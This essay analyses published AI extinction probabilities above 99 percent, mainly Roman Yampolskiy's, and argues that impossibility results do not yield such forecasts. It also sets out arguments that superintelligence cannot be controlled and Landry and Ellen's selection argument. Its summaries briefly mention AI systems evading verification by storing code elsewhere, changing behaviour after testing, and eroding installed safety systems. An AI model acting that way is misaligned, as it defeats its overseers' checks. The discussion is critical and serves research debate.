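# Deriving extinction probabilities above 99 percent from AI impossibility results

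## What a probability of doom and an impossibility result each say

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Axios' September 2026 explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Other reports of Yampolskiy's estimate range from 99.9 to 99.999999 percent.

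Yampolskiy's number is unusual for both its size and its grounds. He bases it on the claim that perfect control of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses all humans in all cognitive domains, is provably impossible. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a related argument. A proof of this kind would show that nobody can guarantee a system will never fail, but it would not show how likely failure is, which is what a forecast estimates. Nobody can guarantee that a particular airliner will land safely, yet airliners almost always do. There is also no guarantee that a man who plays Russian roulette every morning with one round in six chambers will survive, and after thirty mornings the chance that he is dead is above 99 percent. Since the risks differ this much when a guarantee is missing in both cases, anyone who goes from an impossibility proof to a number like 99.9 percent needs at least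 one further premise.

### Which event, by when, and given what

To judge whether a p(doom) is too high, we need to know which event it is the probability of. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who worry about AI risk to drop the term, in part because listeners can't tell which event is meant. It could be that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability in every area), or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King adds that there are about ten more candidates. He labels his post speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, but this point needs little evidence, since these are different events and one person can consistently give them very different probabilities.

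People can also give the same probability for very different reasons. Someone who doubts that language models can ever become AGI and someone who thinks a superintelligence would be easy to align (give goals compatible with ours) might both answer "2 percent".

Take the event first. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper that tries to estimate p(doom), distinguish four outcomes:

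- extinction, in which no humans remain;
- near-extinction, in which the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or steer their own future;
- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

Their definition of doom covers everything on the list except mere loss of control. They note that a stricter definition has a lower probability. Suppose a person gives 10 percent to extinction and another 30 percent to a future in which humans survive but have no say in anything. With the same beliefs, her p(doom) is 10 percent if doom means only extinction and 40 percent if it includes both outcomes.

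A commenter under King's post gave a hypothetical example of two people misunderstanding each other's p(doom). Alice says hers is 90 percent, meaning that AI will probably disempower humanity. Bob thinks she means that AI will kill everyone, which he finds implausible, so he replies that his is 5 percent and that AI is worth the risk. But Bob puts the chance of disempowerment at 95 percent, five points higher than Alice does, and accepts it as part of developing AI. They disagree about whether disempowerment is acceptable, but they never discuss that.

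An impossibility proof about control bears most directly on loss of control, the one outcome that Cappelen and colleagues leave out of their definition. If the headline figure is for extinction, the argument still has to establish how likely loss of control is to lead to extinction.

The time span can change a figure just as much. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were a constant 1 percent a year, the total chance would be a little under 10 percent over a decade and about 63 percent over a century. People use very different spans. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a few thousand years. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses p(doom) for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. The researchers whose warnings prompted the Axios explainer were talking about the next decade.

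A probability of doom may also be conditional, meaning that it is the probability of doom given that someone builds an AI powerful enough to cause it. The unconditional probability is that number multiplied by the probability that someone builds such an AI. A model from Cappelen and colleagues illustrates the effect. In it, humanity has four chances to survive: the science proves too hard, the world bans the research, powerful AI systems turn out to have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A "moderate optimist" who gives each a 50 percent chance of working arrives at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

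But the first two chances cover cases where extremely powerful AI never arrives. Without them, the same optimist's figure is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The table repeats this calculation for all five imaginary forecasters to whom the paper assigns exact numbers; the last column is derived from their inputs.

| Forecaster in Cappelen and colleagues | Chance that extremely powerful AI arrives | Doom overall | Doom, given that it arrives |
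|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 72% | 21.6% | 30% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" (hopes for a ban) | 66.5% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 65.6% | 81% |

The strong optimist's two answers differ by a factor of a hundred. The pessimist's are fairly close, because the overall probability of doom can't be higher than the probability that powerful AI arrives. Somebody who puts doom at 99.9 percent overall must therefore be at least 99.9 percent sure that humanity will build powerful AI, and that no ban, technical dead end or unrelated collapse will prevent it. A 99.9 percent probability of doom given superintelligence implies nothing about whether superintelligence will be built. A headline that gives only "99.9 percent" could mean either.

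King mentions some smaller ambiguities. A person may report what her own arguments imply, or what she believes after allowing for informed people who disagree, and the second number is often much less extreme. In the comments, he also agreed that a high figure might come from a worry about bioterrorism, which a listener then attributes to AI. He complains that some people now use a high p(doom) as a badge of membership or a conversation-starter. To the extent he is right, a published figure is weaker evidence of what the speaker expects.

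### What each extra nine adds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing probabilities close to 100 percent. The difference between 99 percent and 99.999999 percent is less than one percentage point, but odds show how large it is. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 99 percent is odds of 99 to 1, 99.9 percent is 999 to 1, and 99.999999 percent is about 100 million to 1. A 99 percent probability of extinction implies a one in a hundred chance of survival. At 99.999999 percent, the chance of survival is one in a hundred million, which is a million times smaller.

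Raising a probability from 50 percent to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 99. Raising it from 99 percent to 99.999999 percent multiplies them by about a million, even though the probability rises by less than one percentage point.

Odds also give a sensible meaning to being roughly right. One of King's commenters objected that any p(doom) is accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and that multiplying and dividing a typical figure by ten covers nearly everything from 0 to 100 percent. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. Ten percent is odds of 1 to 9, so a factor of ten in either direction gives a range from about 1 percent to about 50 percent, which is wide but still informative. Around 99 percent, the same factor gives a range from about 91 to 99.9 percent. A forecaster who could be off by a factor of ten, which seems a modest allowance for this question, can therefore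 hardly tell 99 percent from 99.9. The figure of 99.999999 percent is far outside that range. Its odds are about a million times those of 99 percent, so someone who gives it is making a different claim from someone who says 99 percent.

The difference between the two probabilities doesn't matter for some purposes. A government that believed either one would forbid superintelligence. But as claims about how much a person knows, they differ greatly, and the usual standard for such claims is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she announces a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for her other percentages. If it stays dry on one in ten of the days for which she announced a 99 percent chance, she is overconfident, even if her reasons sounded good.

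A probability of doom can't be checked against repeated outcomes, because doom happens at most once, and if it is extinction, nobody will be left to check the estimate. Axios quotes Hinton, who has offered an estimate himself, as saying that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can still be more or less reasonable, so the numbers aren't meaningless, but they can only be checked indirectly.

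### What a proof of impossibility rules out

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can do a stated task under stated assumptions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of several dozen such results, defines it as a demonstration that nobody can solve a problem "as described in the claim". Reading one therefore mostly involves working out exactly what problem the claim describes.

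The textbook case of an impossibility result is the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. It would be useful to have a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program will halt. No such checker can exist, and the proof of this goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

1. Suppose that somebody has written the checker.
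2. Use it to write a second program, the contrarian. The contrarian takes the text of a program, asks the checker what that program would do if it received its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If the answer is "halts", the contrarian loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", it stops.
3. Now give the contrarian its own text. If the checker answers "halts", the contrarian loops. If the checker answers "runs forever", the contrarian stops. The checker is wrong either way, which contradicts the supposition.

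The proof does not depend on how the checker works internally, so faster hardware or a cleverer design cannot help. Impossibility results appeal to people who worry about superintelligence largely because they are general enough to hold for machines that nobody has built yet.

The proof shows that no single checker can determine for every program whether it halts, but it is often easy to tell whether a particular program does. For example, a program that prints one line and stops plainly halts. Any checker must fail on infinitely many programs, because if it failed on only a finite number, someone could add the right answers by hand and make it perfect. Those failures can still be a tiny share of the programs that people actually write, and the proof doesn't establish how large that share is.

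The assumptions matter just as much, and some matter more than others. The proof requires the checker to always answer. If it can reply "unknown", the contradiction disappears, but some cases go unanswered. Engineers have built tools of this kind that prove termination for industrial software, including Windows device drivers, and that give up rarely enough to be useful. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of internal states, so if left to itself it must eventually either stop or repeat a state, and in principle one could wait to see which happens. This is of little practical use, because a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, and the wait could outlast the galaxy.

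Relaxing some assumptions turns a proven impossibility into a workable branch of engineering, while relaxing others changes almost nothing in practice. The proof does not show which assumptions are which, so someone has to work that out for each theorem and each application. A theorem can be correct even if its application to AI fails. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems in their survey are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

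Yampolskiy and his coauthors are also careful about what the results in the halting problem's family establish, concluding that these "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This claim concerns what people can prove in advance. A program that no checker can certify may still do exactly what its author wanted every time it runs.

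## The published figures above 99 percent

Yampolskiy and his coauthors deny in their survey that anyone can guarantee safety, which is a much weaker claim than a 99.999999 percent probability of extinction. The percentages attributed to him come from interviews and news reports, and usually the interviewer or reporter supplied the number. His own statements are more conditional, and most contain no number.

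### The 2024 book and the paper behind it

In February 2024 the publisher Taylor & Francis announced Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. SciTechDaily ran the announcement as *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), in which Yampolskiy warns of "an almost guaranteed event with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe". The Debrief attributes the same line to a statement from the publisher.

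The event he calls almost guaranteed is "the development of AI superintelligence", as he specifies further down, not a catastrophe. He says the outcome "could be prosperity or extinction", and the announcement gives no percentage for either.

Several of the other quotations in the announcement are years older and come almost word for word from Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. That paper's introduction, discussion and conclusions contain neither the line about an almost guaranteed event nor a probability of extinction. He concludes that advanced systems "will always present certain level of risk", which is compatible with almost any p(doom) above zero. He also writes that researchers can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts", which is hard to reconcile with doom being almost certain whatever they do.

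In those parts of the paper, he comes closest to an extreme probability when he discusses luck. He argues that most AI projects spend nothing on avoiding side effects, so the first AGI will in effect be a random draw from the designs that are easiest to make. Since safe designs are a tiny minority of an infinite number of possible ones, he concludes that our chance of getting a safe AI on the first attempt by luck is "infinitely small". This claim about likelihood covers only developers who pick a design more or less blindly. He adds that "simple Bayesian analysis" can settle whether AGI or safe AGI is likely to come first, but he doesn't do the analysis.

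Early in the paper he also writes that we don't know the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". The sentence remains, lightly edited, in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). He presumably means the state of knowledge before his own argument, since he says in the introduction that the problem is not solvable. Even so, a reader of only the paper's opening and conclusions would not guess that his p(doom) is 99.999999 percent.

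### Eight nines in the spring of 2024

The figure of 99.999999 percent appeared in the spring of 2024. Elon Musk had told the Abundance Summit that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that", and Yampolskiy responded in an interview with Business Insider. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April, reports that Yampolskiy puts the odds of AI "wiping out humanity" at 99.999999 percent.

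This number seems the most likely of those on record to have come from Yampolskiy himself. But TechRadar gives it in the reporter's words, and doesn't specify a time span or whether it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence.

IBTimes UK headlined another report of his comments *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*. As a report of a forecast, the headline would be badly wrong, because the odds implied by 99 percent and 99.999999 percent differ by a factor of about a million, and a "risk to humanity" need not be extinction. Two years later, Yampolskiy gave a reason to think that the difference between the two figures never mattered.

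### What Yampolskiy told Lex Fridman

Yampolskiy appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2024. Fridman said in his introduction that engineers who build AI systems tend to put the probability of AGI killing all humans at 1 to 20 percent, and that Yampolskiy puts it at "99.99 and many more nines percent". That number is Fridman's, and Yampolskiy never states a probability of doom anywhere in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*.

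Fridman opened by asking Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilization and, when asked for a time frame, suggested the next hundred years. Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he called impossible by analogy with a perpetual motion machine. He said Fridman was really asking for the chances that we create "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and that it stays free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He gave no number for either question, although he clearly thinks the chances of such bug-free software are close to zero. Within a century, the chance of a bug equals the chance of extinction only if at least one bug is certain to be fatal.

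He says "99.9" only once in the interview, more than an hour in, while discussing formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what its designers intended. He says we can get to 99.9 percent, and closer still with more resources, but never to 100. The figure refers to how much assurance engineers can achieve, which is nearly the opposite of a probability of doom.

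When Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely it is that we live in a simulation, he replied that he knows never to say 100 percent, "but pretty close to that". If he thinks of doom in the same way, his string of nines may mean that he is certain but avoids saying 100 percent.

Fridman also asked Yampolskiy whether his biggest concern was literally extinction, suggesting that most of the futures we wouldn't want don't involve everybody dying. "I think about a lot of things," Yampolskiy answered. He named extinction, then suffering so bad that people wish they were dead, then ikigai risk, in which machines do every job and people have nothing left to contribute. Ikigai is the Japanese word for what gives a person's life meaning. He added a future in which AI systems keep us safe and alive but we decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". In summary, he said that if we create general superintelligences,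 he doesn't see a good outcome for humanity in the long term. This claim is conditional on someone building them, has no deadline, and covers much more than extinction.

Near the end of the interview, Fridman asked Yampolskiy to imagine looking back in a hundred years, finding that he had been wrong, and explaining why. Yampolskiy said there were many possibilities. A catastrophe might have prevented the development of advanced microchips, somebody might have found a way to build AI without neural networks that somehow avoids the problems he describes, or aliens might have given us a friendly superintelligence. Not all of these are serious, but the first two are real ways for humanity to survive the century. A person who gave an unconditional probability of 99.99 percent to extinction within a hundred years would have to give all such possibilities a combined probability of at most one in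 ten thousand, and nothing in the interview suggests that Yampolskiy had calculated that total.

### How 99.9 percent reached the headlines

Within days of the episode, Ana Altchek wrote in Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* that Yampolskiy told Fridman he "pegs it as 99.9% within the next hundred years". He did not say this. Fridman suggested the hundred years, and the killing of all humans came from Fridman's introduction. The 99.9 could be shortened from Fridman's "99.99 and many more nines", or it could come from the remark about verification. Altchek does not explain it. She reports that Yampolskiy also predicts suffering and loss of purpose as possible outcomes, but the headline mentions only extinction.

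Windows Central later repeated the 99.9 percent figure in an article that also refers to the podcast. In September 2026, Axios gave 99.99 percent, which matches Fridman's phrase without the "many more nines". Axios warns that people mean different things by "doom", but it doesn't specify which meaning applies to Yampolskiy's figure.

The range of 99.9 to 99.999999 percent combines two press figures from the same few months. It is not a forecaster's margin of uncertainty, and nothing in the interview cited for the lower figure supports it.

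On the usual lists of prominent people's estimates, nobody except Yampolskiy is above 99 percent. The closest is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, at "above 95 percent". That could mean 99 percent or more, but there is little sign that he relies on an impossibility proof. In the control paper, Yampolskiy quotes him on two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says that all his own uses were of the second type. Yampolskiy then says he will aim for the first.

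### The 2026 explanation

On 1 September 2026 Nate Hagens interviewed Yampolskiy for The Great Simplification, a podcast mostly about energy, ecology and the limits of economic growth. Hagens, too, raised the figure himself, saying that many listeners would have heard Yampolskiy put the odds that AI eventually causes human extinction "north of ninety-nine percent". A minute later he asked whether those odds had changed recently.

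Yampolskiy replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared it to the odds that you could make a perpetual motion device, which he said you would put at zero. He meant the figure as a general statement that nobody could control a general superintelligence, "not a percentage where each nine has connection to some property of a model". Once one exists, he said, it is only "a question of time before it decides to do something with us".

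The software-generated transcript contains errors. It quotes Yampolskiy as saying that you "can build a perpetual motion device", where his argument requires "can't". The word "model" is also ambiguous. He may mean that the nines don't correspond to any feature of an AI system, or that they don't come from a forecasting model. On either reading, the number of nines carries no information.

The table puts the statements in order. "None" means that the speaker or writer gave no time span or condition with the statement.

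| Date | Source of the statement | Figure or wording | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Yampolskiy, control paper | "will always present certain level of risk" | Unspecified harm | Always | Advanced AI exists |
| February 2024 | Yampolskiy, in the publisher's text on SciTechDaily | "almost guaranteed event" | Development of superintelligence | None | None |
| April 2024 | TechRadar, after his Business Insider interview | 99.999999% | AI "wiping out humanity" | None | None |
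| June 2024 | Fridman, introducing him on the Lex Fridman Podcast | "99.99 and many more nines percent" | AGI kills all humans | None | None |
| June 2024 | Yampolskiy, in reply to Fridman | "it's impossible" | Permanently safe superintelligence | A hundred years or more | Superintelligence exists |
| June 2024 | Altchek, Business Insider | 99.9% | Human extinction | A hundred years | None |
| September 2026 | Hagens, on The Great Simplification | "north of ninety-nine percent" | Human extinction | "Eventually" | None |
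| September 2026 | Yampolskiy, in reply to Hagens | "represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" | Loss of control, then "something" | "A question of time" | "If we build general superintelligence" |
| September 2026 | Axios | 99.99% | "Doom", in any of several senses | None | None |

If we take the 2026 explanation at face value, the figure means that something can't be done and isn't an estimate. This agrees with the reply to Fridman two years earlier, where a request for a probability got the same comparison with perpetual motion. It would also make IBTimes UK's headline harmless, because losing six nines from 99.999999 percent would change a forecast but not a claim of impossibility. But then the figure doesn't belong in a list next to Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, as if the two men had answered the same question.

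An impossibility result can justify an extreme probability, but only for the thing it shows to be impossible. A physicist can put the odds that a perpetual motion machine will work at zero without showing her calibration record, but that zero isn't a forecast of what will happen to the inventor. Yampolskiy's impossibility claim is likewise about building a controlled superintelligence, while the headline figure is about what happens to the people who try. The only link he offers Hagens between the two is the remark that sooner or later the system will decide to "do something with us". He lists suffering, loss of meaning and life in a zoo among the possibilities, so he can't simply take "something" to mean extinction.

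The explanation doesn't fit everything he has said, either. Yampolskiy asked Fridman for a time frame, which he wouldn't need if he were only stating an impossibility. His reply about bugs over a hundred years is at least partly an argument about likelihood. He told Hagens that he had once argued at a climate conference that the AI risk would materialise in "two, three years", which is a forecast. Hagens mentioned a 99 percent chance of extinction more than once, and Yampolskiy never disowned it. Perhaps he thinks extinction is close to certain once superintelligence exists, and uses the number as a rough way to say so. In that case the number is an estimate, and it depends on other premises besides the impossibility of control.

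Yampolskiy almost certainly does not hold an unconditional probability of 99.999999 percent. When Hagens asked for the odds that some group will build general superintelligence, he gave none. He said that the labs would probably get there next year, but later in the interview he said only that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could start around then, and that he didn't know how long it would take. He also wants a permanent ban on building general superintelligence, and he saw some positive signs. By his account, the US government had banned a few models, which he called "very promising", and at least two labs had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks. An unconditional 99.999999 percent would leave one chance in a hundred million for all routes to survival combined, including the ban, and he could not believe that while finding this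 news promising.

Yampolskiy's case for a ban doesn't need such a figure either. When Fridman doubted that AI tools would easily turn into agents with their own aims, Yampolskiy conceded that Fridman might be completely right and asked him what probability he would give it. "You may be 10% wrong," Yampolskiy said, "but we're betting all of humanity on this distribution."

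## Two arguments from impossibility to near-certain extinction

Yampolskiy told Hagens that his figure expresses the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence, so his case for near-certain extinction has to start from his argument about control. He makes that argument partly in the 2020 control paper and partly in the interview with Fridman. Landry and Ellen give a different argument for extinction, in which the AI's goals hardly matter.

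### Yampolskiy's argument from control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence," so a solution must provide both safety and control. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself, because a method that controlled it would also work for weaker systems and because he expects technology to produce such a system eventually. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and safe, and leaves the cases in between for future work. Impossibility in the hardest case doesn't imply impossibility in those cases.

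He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it looks for a safe place to stop, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. Explicit control is dangerous and incomplete, since no system can comply with the order "Disobey!" Delegated control leaves the AI in charge. Implicit and aligned control, he writes, trade safety against control "without guaranteeing either".

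When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, a reader objected that Yampolskiy deals with two extremes and dismisses everything between them. That seems right, since a car that drives its passengers to the next rest stop may serve them well for years without guaranteeing anything. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary featured some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. The argument is considerably stronger with those results included, and it runs roughly as follows.

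1. To control a superintelligence safely, people would have to predict what it will do, understand why it does it, and verify that it does what they intended. From control theory, Yampolskiy takes the result that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and he argues that people can't model something more intelligent than they are. He adds a general rule: if solving a problem requires solving a sub-problem that nobody can solve, nobody can solve the problem either.

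2. People can't do any of these things completely. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. An explanation of its decisions would either be too large for anyone to take in or leave something out. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared the short kind to a list of the "top 10 reasons you got fired". As for verification, whatever checks the system is itself a person or a piece of software that somebody would have to check. He does allow for partial success, since unpredictability in his sense is compatible with statistical predictions that are better than chance.

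3. The best anyone can achieve is therefore "safer AI", which is not good enough when extinction is possible. Yampolskiy writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety", and the journal version by Yampolskiy keeps the claim that anything short of 100 percent safe AI is insufficient. His support is that failures grow with capability. He has collected AI accidents for years and finds them proportionate to what each system could do: a tic-tac-toe program loses a game it should have drawn, and a spell checker misspells a word. A system that could affect all of humanity would fail on that scale.

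4. The system will not stay as it was when people tested it. It learns, rewrites its own code and meets people who want to misuse it. Engineers can verify fixed code, but their guarantee doesn't extend to the next version, and a system could evade the check by storing parts of its code elsewhere. A test can catch a system that lies, but no test can rule out that it will change its behaviour later. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people do this too. Someone who grew up in a religious family reads some new books and gives up the religion, and an employee who follows orders may act differently once he is the boss.

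5. Defenders have to stop every exploit, while an attacker needs only one. A narrow system can make a finite number of mistakes, so in theory its designers could prevent them all. Yampolskiy argues that a general system can go wrong in infinitely many ways, and that each safety patch introduces new vulnerabilities. He cites what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, that every security system eventually fails. If yours has not failed yet, "just wait longer".

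6. There is no second chance. The victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and a new credit card, as Yampolskiy pointed out to Fridman, but nobody can issue a new humanity. He doesn't expect smaller disasters to serve as a warning either. He thinks they work like vaccines: after an accident that kills twelve people, everyone else notices that they are still here and carries on.

7. Over a long enough period, a lethal failure is therefore all but certain. Yampolskiy asked Fridman to imagine a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That is about three billion billion decisions, and he expects at least one to go wrong however much effort goes into verification.

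Yampolskiy also makes a direct claim about likelihood in the 2020 paper. He writes that without "an effective safety program", misaligned AI is "the only outcome we will get", and he calls it an "almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". His publisher's 2024 announcement applied the phrase to the development of superintelligence, which is a much less alarming claim. But the 2020 claim is conditional on nobody having an effective safety programme, and Yampolskiy writes only that misaligned AI has the "potential" to cause a catastrophe. Deriving a p(doom) above 99 percent from it requires showing that no safety programme could be effective enough and that the potential would almost always be realised.

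### The perpetual safety machine

A perpetual motion machine would run forever without a source of energy. Physicists reject every design for one without looking for the faulty part, because any such machine would violate a law of thermodynamics. When Yampolskiy calls safe superintelligence a "perpetual safety machine", he means that we can reject proposals for controlling it in the same way. Without knowing what future safety mechanisms will be, he predicts that every one of them "will fall short and eventually fail in some way".

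Yampolskiy's argument is about perpetual safety. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that developers may do a good job with "GPT-5, six, seven". He said that defenders can keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large. Years of safe operation would therefore not count against his claim, just as a wheel that spins for a long time before friction stops it doesn't show that perpetual motion is possible.

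The comparison needs a counterpart to the conservation of energy. The closest candidate in the paper is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby likening this law to the conservation of energy, which also seemed merely negative at first, as if it only ruled out perpetual motion. The comparison would be exact if a law of this kind ruled out lasting control of a superintelligence, but engineers might still regulate the system well enough if the law ruled out only perfect regulation.

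Yampolskiy applies the same idea to software when he demands a century of "zero bugs". Companies release ordinary software with bugs and fix them after users run into them, which works because the users survive. Yampolskiy said that people had pushed every large language model he knew of into doing something its developers didn't intend. Fridman replied that it's a big leap from unintended behaviour to the destruction of human civilization. Yampolskiy agreed that today's failures are small, and said this is because today's systems can't do more damage.

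### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof lies on those who believe AI can be controlled. Computer scientists, he writes, normally check that a problem doesn't belong to a known class of unsolvable problems before they put resources into solving it. For AI control, he found neither a proof nor a rigorous argument that a solution exists. He would like the optimists to supply a constructive proof, meaning an actual method of control and not just an argument that one must exist. He also maintains that only a mathematical proof that safe AI is at least theoretically possible would definitively disprove his findings.

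Yampolskiy quotes people who see this differently. Yudkowsky warned that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that one counterexample would refute it. People once called flying machines and trips to the Moon impossible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved. Yampolskiy agrees with Yudkowsky that one should study the problem closely before declaring it impossible, and he regards his paper as that study.

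Yampolskiy's burden of proof is an ordinary rule for deciding what companies may build. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe, and a regulator can refuse approval without believing that the drug would probably kill anyone. Similarly, a person could accept Yampolskiy's burden of proof, support a ban on superintelligence, and have a p(doom) of 20 percent, because the rule determines who has to convince whom. To reach 99 percent, Yampolskiy needs his positive argument that control fails.

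### Landry and Ellen's argument from selection

Forrest Landry is a systems theorist and philosopher. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has spent years explaining Landry's reasoning to AI safety researchers. The main statement of it is Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* (2023), though Ellen credits all of the technical argument to Landry. They call the process they describe substrate-needs convergence. A system's substrate is the physical material it consists of, and they claim that what this material needs will matter more in the long run than what the system's designers wanted.

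Ellen defines general AI as "self-sufficient learning machinery" that adjusts itself to bring about outcomes in many areas and no longer needs people to operate, maintain or produce its parts. A company or an economy that automated its entire production would qualify, and Ellen attributes our habit of picturing a single agent with fixed preferences to human bias. He argues that general AI can't "stay safe", which he defines as not causing the death of all humans.

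1. Machinery that lasts has to keep producing its own parts. Every component wears out, so self-sufficient machinery has to run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants that make replacements. It also has to maintain the surroundings that these facilities require.

2. The conditions that suit the machinery are mostly hostile to human life. Manufacturers heat silicon above 1,400°C to melt it into the ingots from which they cut chips, and the finished chips run best when they are very cold. Humans need to be near room temperature at every stage of life. Ellen warns that temperature is a misleading example, because machines can measure it and control it locally. His claim is that the machinery would need innumerable other conditions, many of which nobody would be tracking.

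3. Variants of the machinery that bring about the conditions they need will persist and spread. Its code and hardware keep changing, and some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last longer or multiply. Over time, these parts become more common. Neither people nor machines have to intend this. It differs in that respect from instrumental convergence, the better-known argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources as a means to it. Instrumental convergence works through planning, whereas substrate-needs convergence works through selection, whatever the plans are.

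4. No control system can correct all of these effects. Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system detects what is happening, models its environment, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its values, and acts to correct it. Each step misses something, and the misses compound. Sensors pick up only some effects, for example, and tiny disturbances can grow into large ones that no simulation foresaw. Correction also has a perverse result. If it removes the harmful variants that it can detect, the undetectable ones have the field to themselves.

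5. The environment therefore drifts until humans can't live in it, whatever goals the designers built in. In Ellen's words, AGI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans."

Ellen uses *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that infects rats, to show how selection can redirect a capable creature. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, a cat eats it, and the parasite reaches its next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. Ellen points out that his analogy is flawed, because a variant can spread through the machinery without harming it. He thinks that, from an evolutionary point of view, the humans would be the parasites, because they hold back the machinery's growth for their own benefit. A safety system they installed would resemble a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and selection would remove it.

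Ellen divides the conclusion into two claims. The first, uncontainability, is that nobody can establish by any method that the probability of human extinction stays below some reasonable maximum. This is a stronger claim than denying that AI can be 100 percent safe, because it implies that nobody could certify even a risk of at most, say, 10 percent. The actual risk could still be low. The second claim, convergence, is that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time, as long as the machinery persists in some form. Ellen considers uncontainability a sufficient reason never to build AGI, but only convergence would make extinction nearly certain.

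Neither man attaches a percentage to this. Ellen explains in a footnote that "long term" means infinite time in theory but "decades to centuries" in practice. Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Evolution is usually much slower, but Ellen gives several reasons to expect machinery to evolve faster. It could repurpose existing code and infrastructure, copy code almost without moving matter, and reproduce hardware in days or months, whereas humans need decades to produce a new adult. He also thinks the Earth is much further from the conditions that machinery needs than from those that we need, so the machinery would have more to change. These are good reasons to think that machines would evolve faster than animals do, but they aren't enough to derive 500 years or any other number.

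### What the argument has been used for, and the attempt to formalise it

Ellen uses the argument to campaign against building any AGI. In *The Control Problem*, he complains that the foundation Open Philanthropy had bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, and asks whether it should hedge by giving a few million to people who investigate whether the problem is unsolvable. In the post by von Wendt and Ellen, Yampolskiy offered to supervise researchers who wanted to work out how particular impossibility results apply to AI, with possible stipends from AI Safety Camp.

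Ellen and Landry used to call their argument a proof, which led readers to expect mathematics. They now prefer "formal reasoning", because Landry works in his own analytical notation, which few AI researchers can follow. Landry began working with Anders Sandberg, long associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on a mathematical model of uncontainability that others could check.

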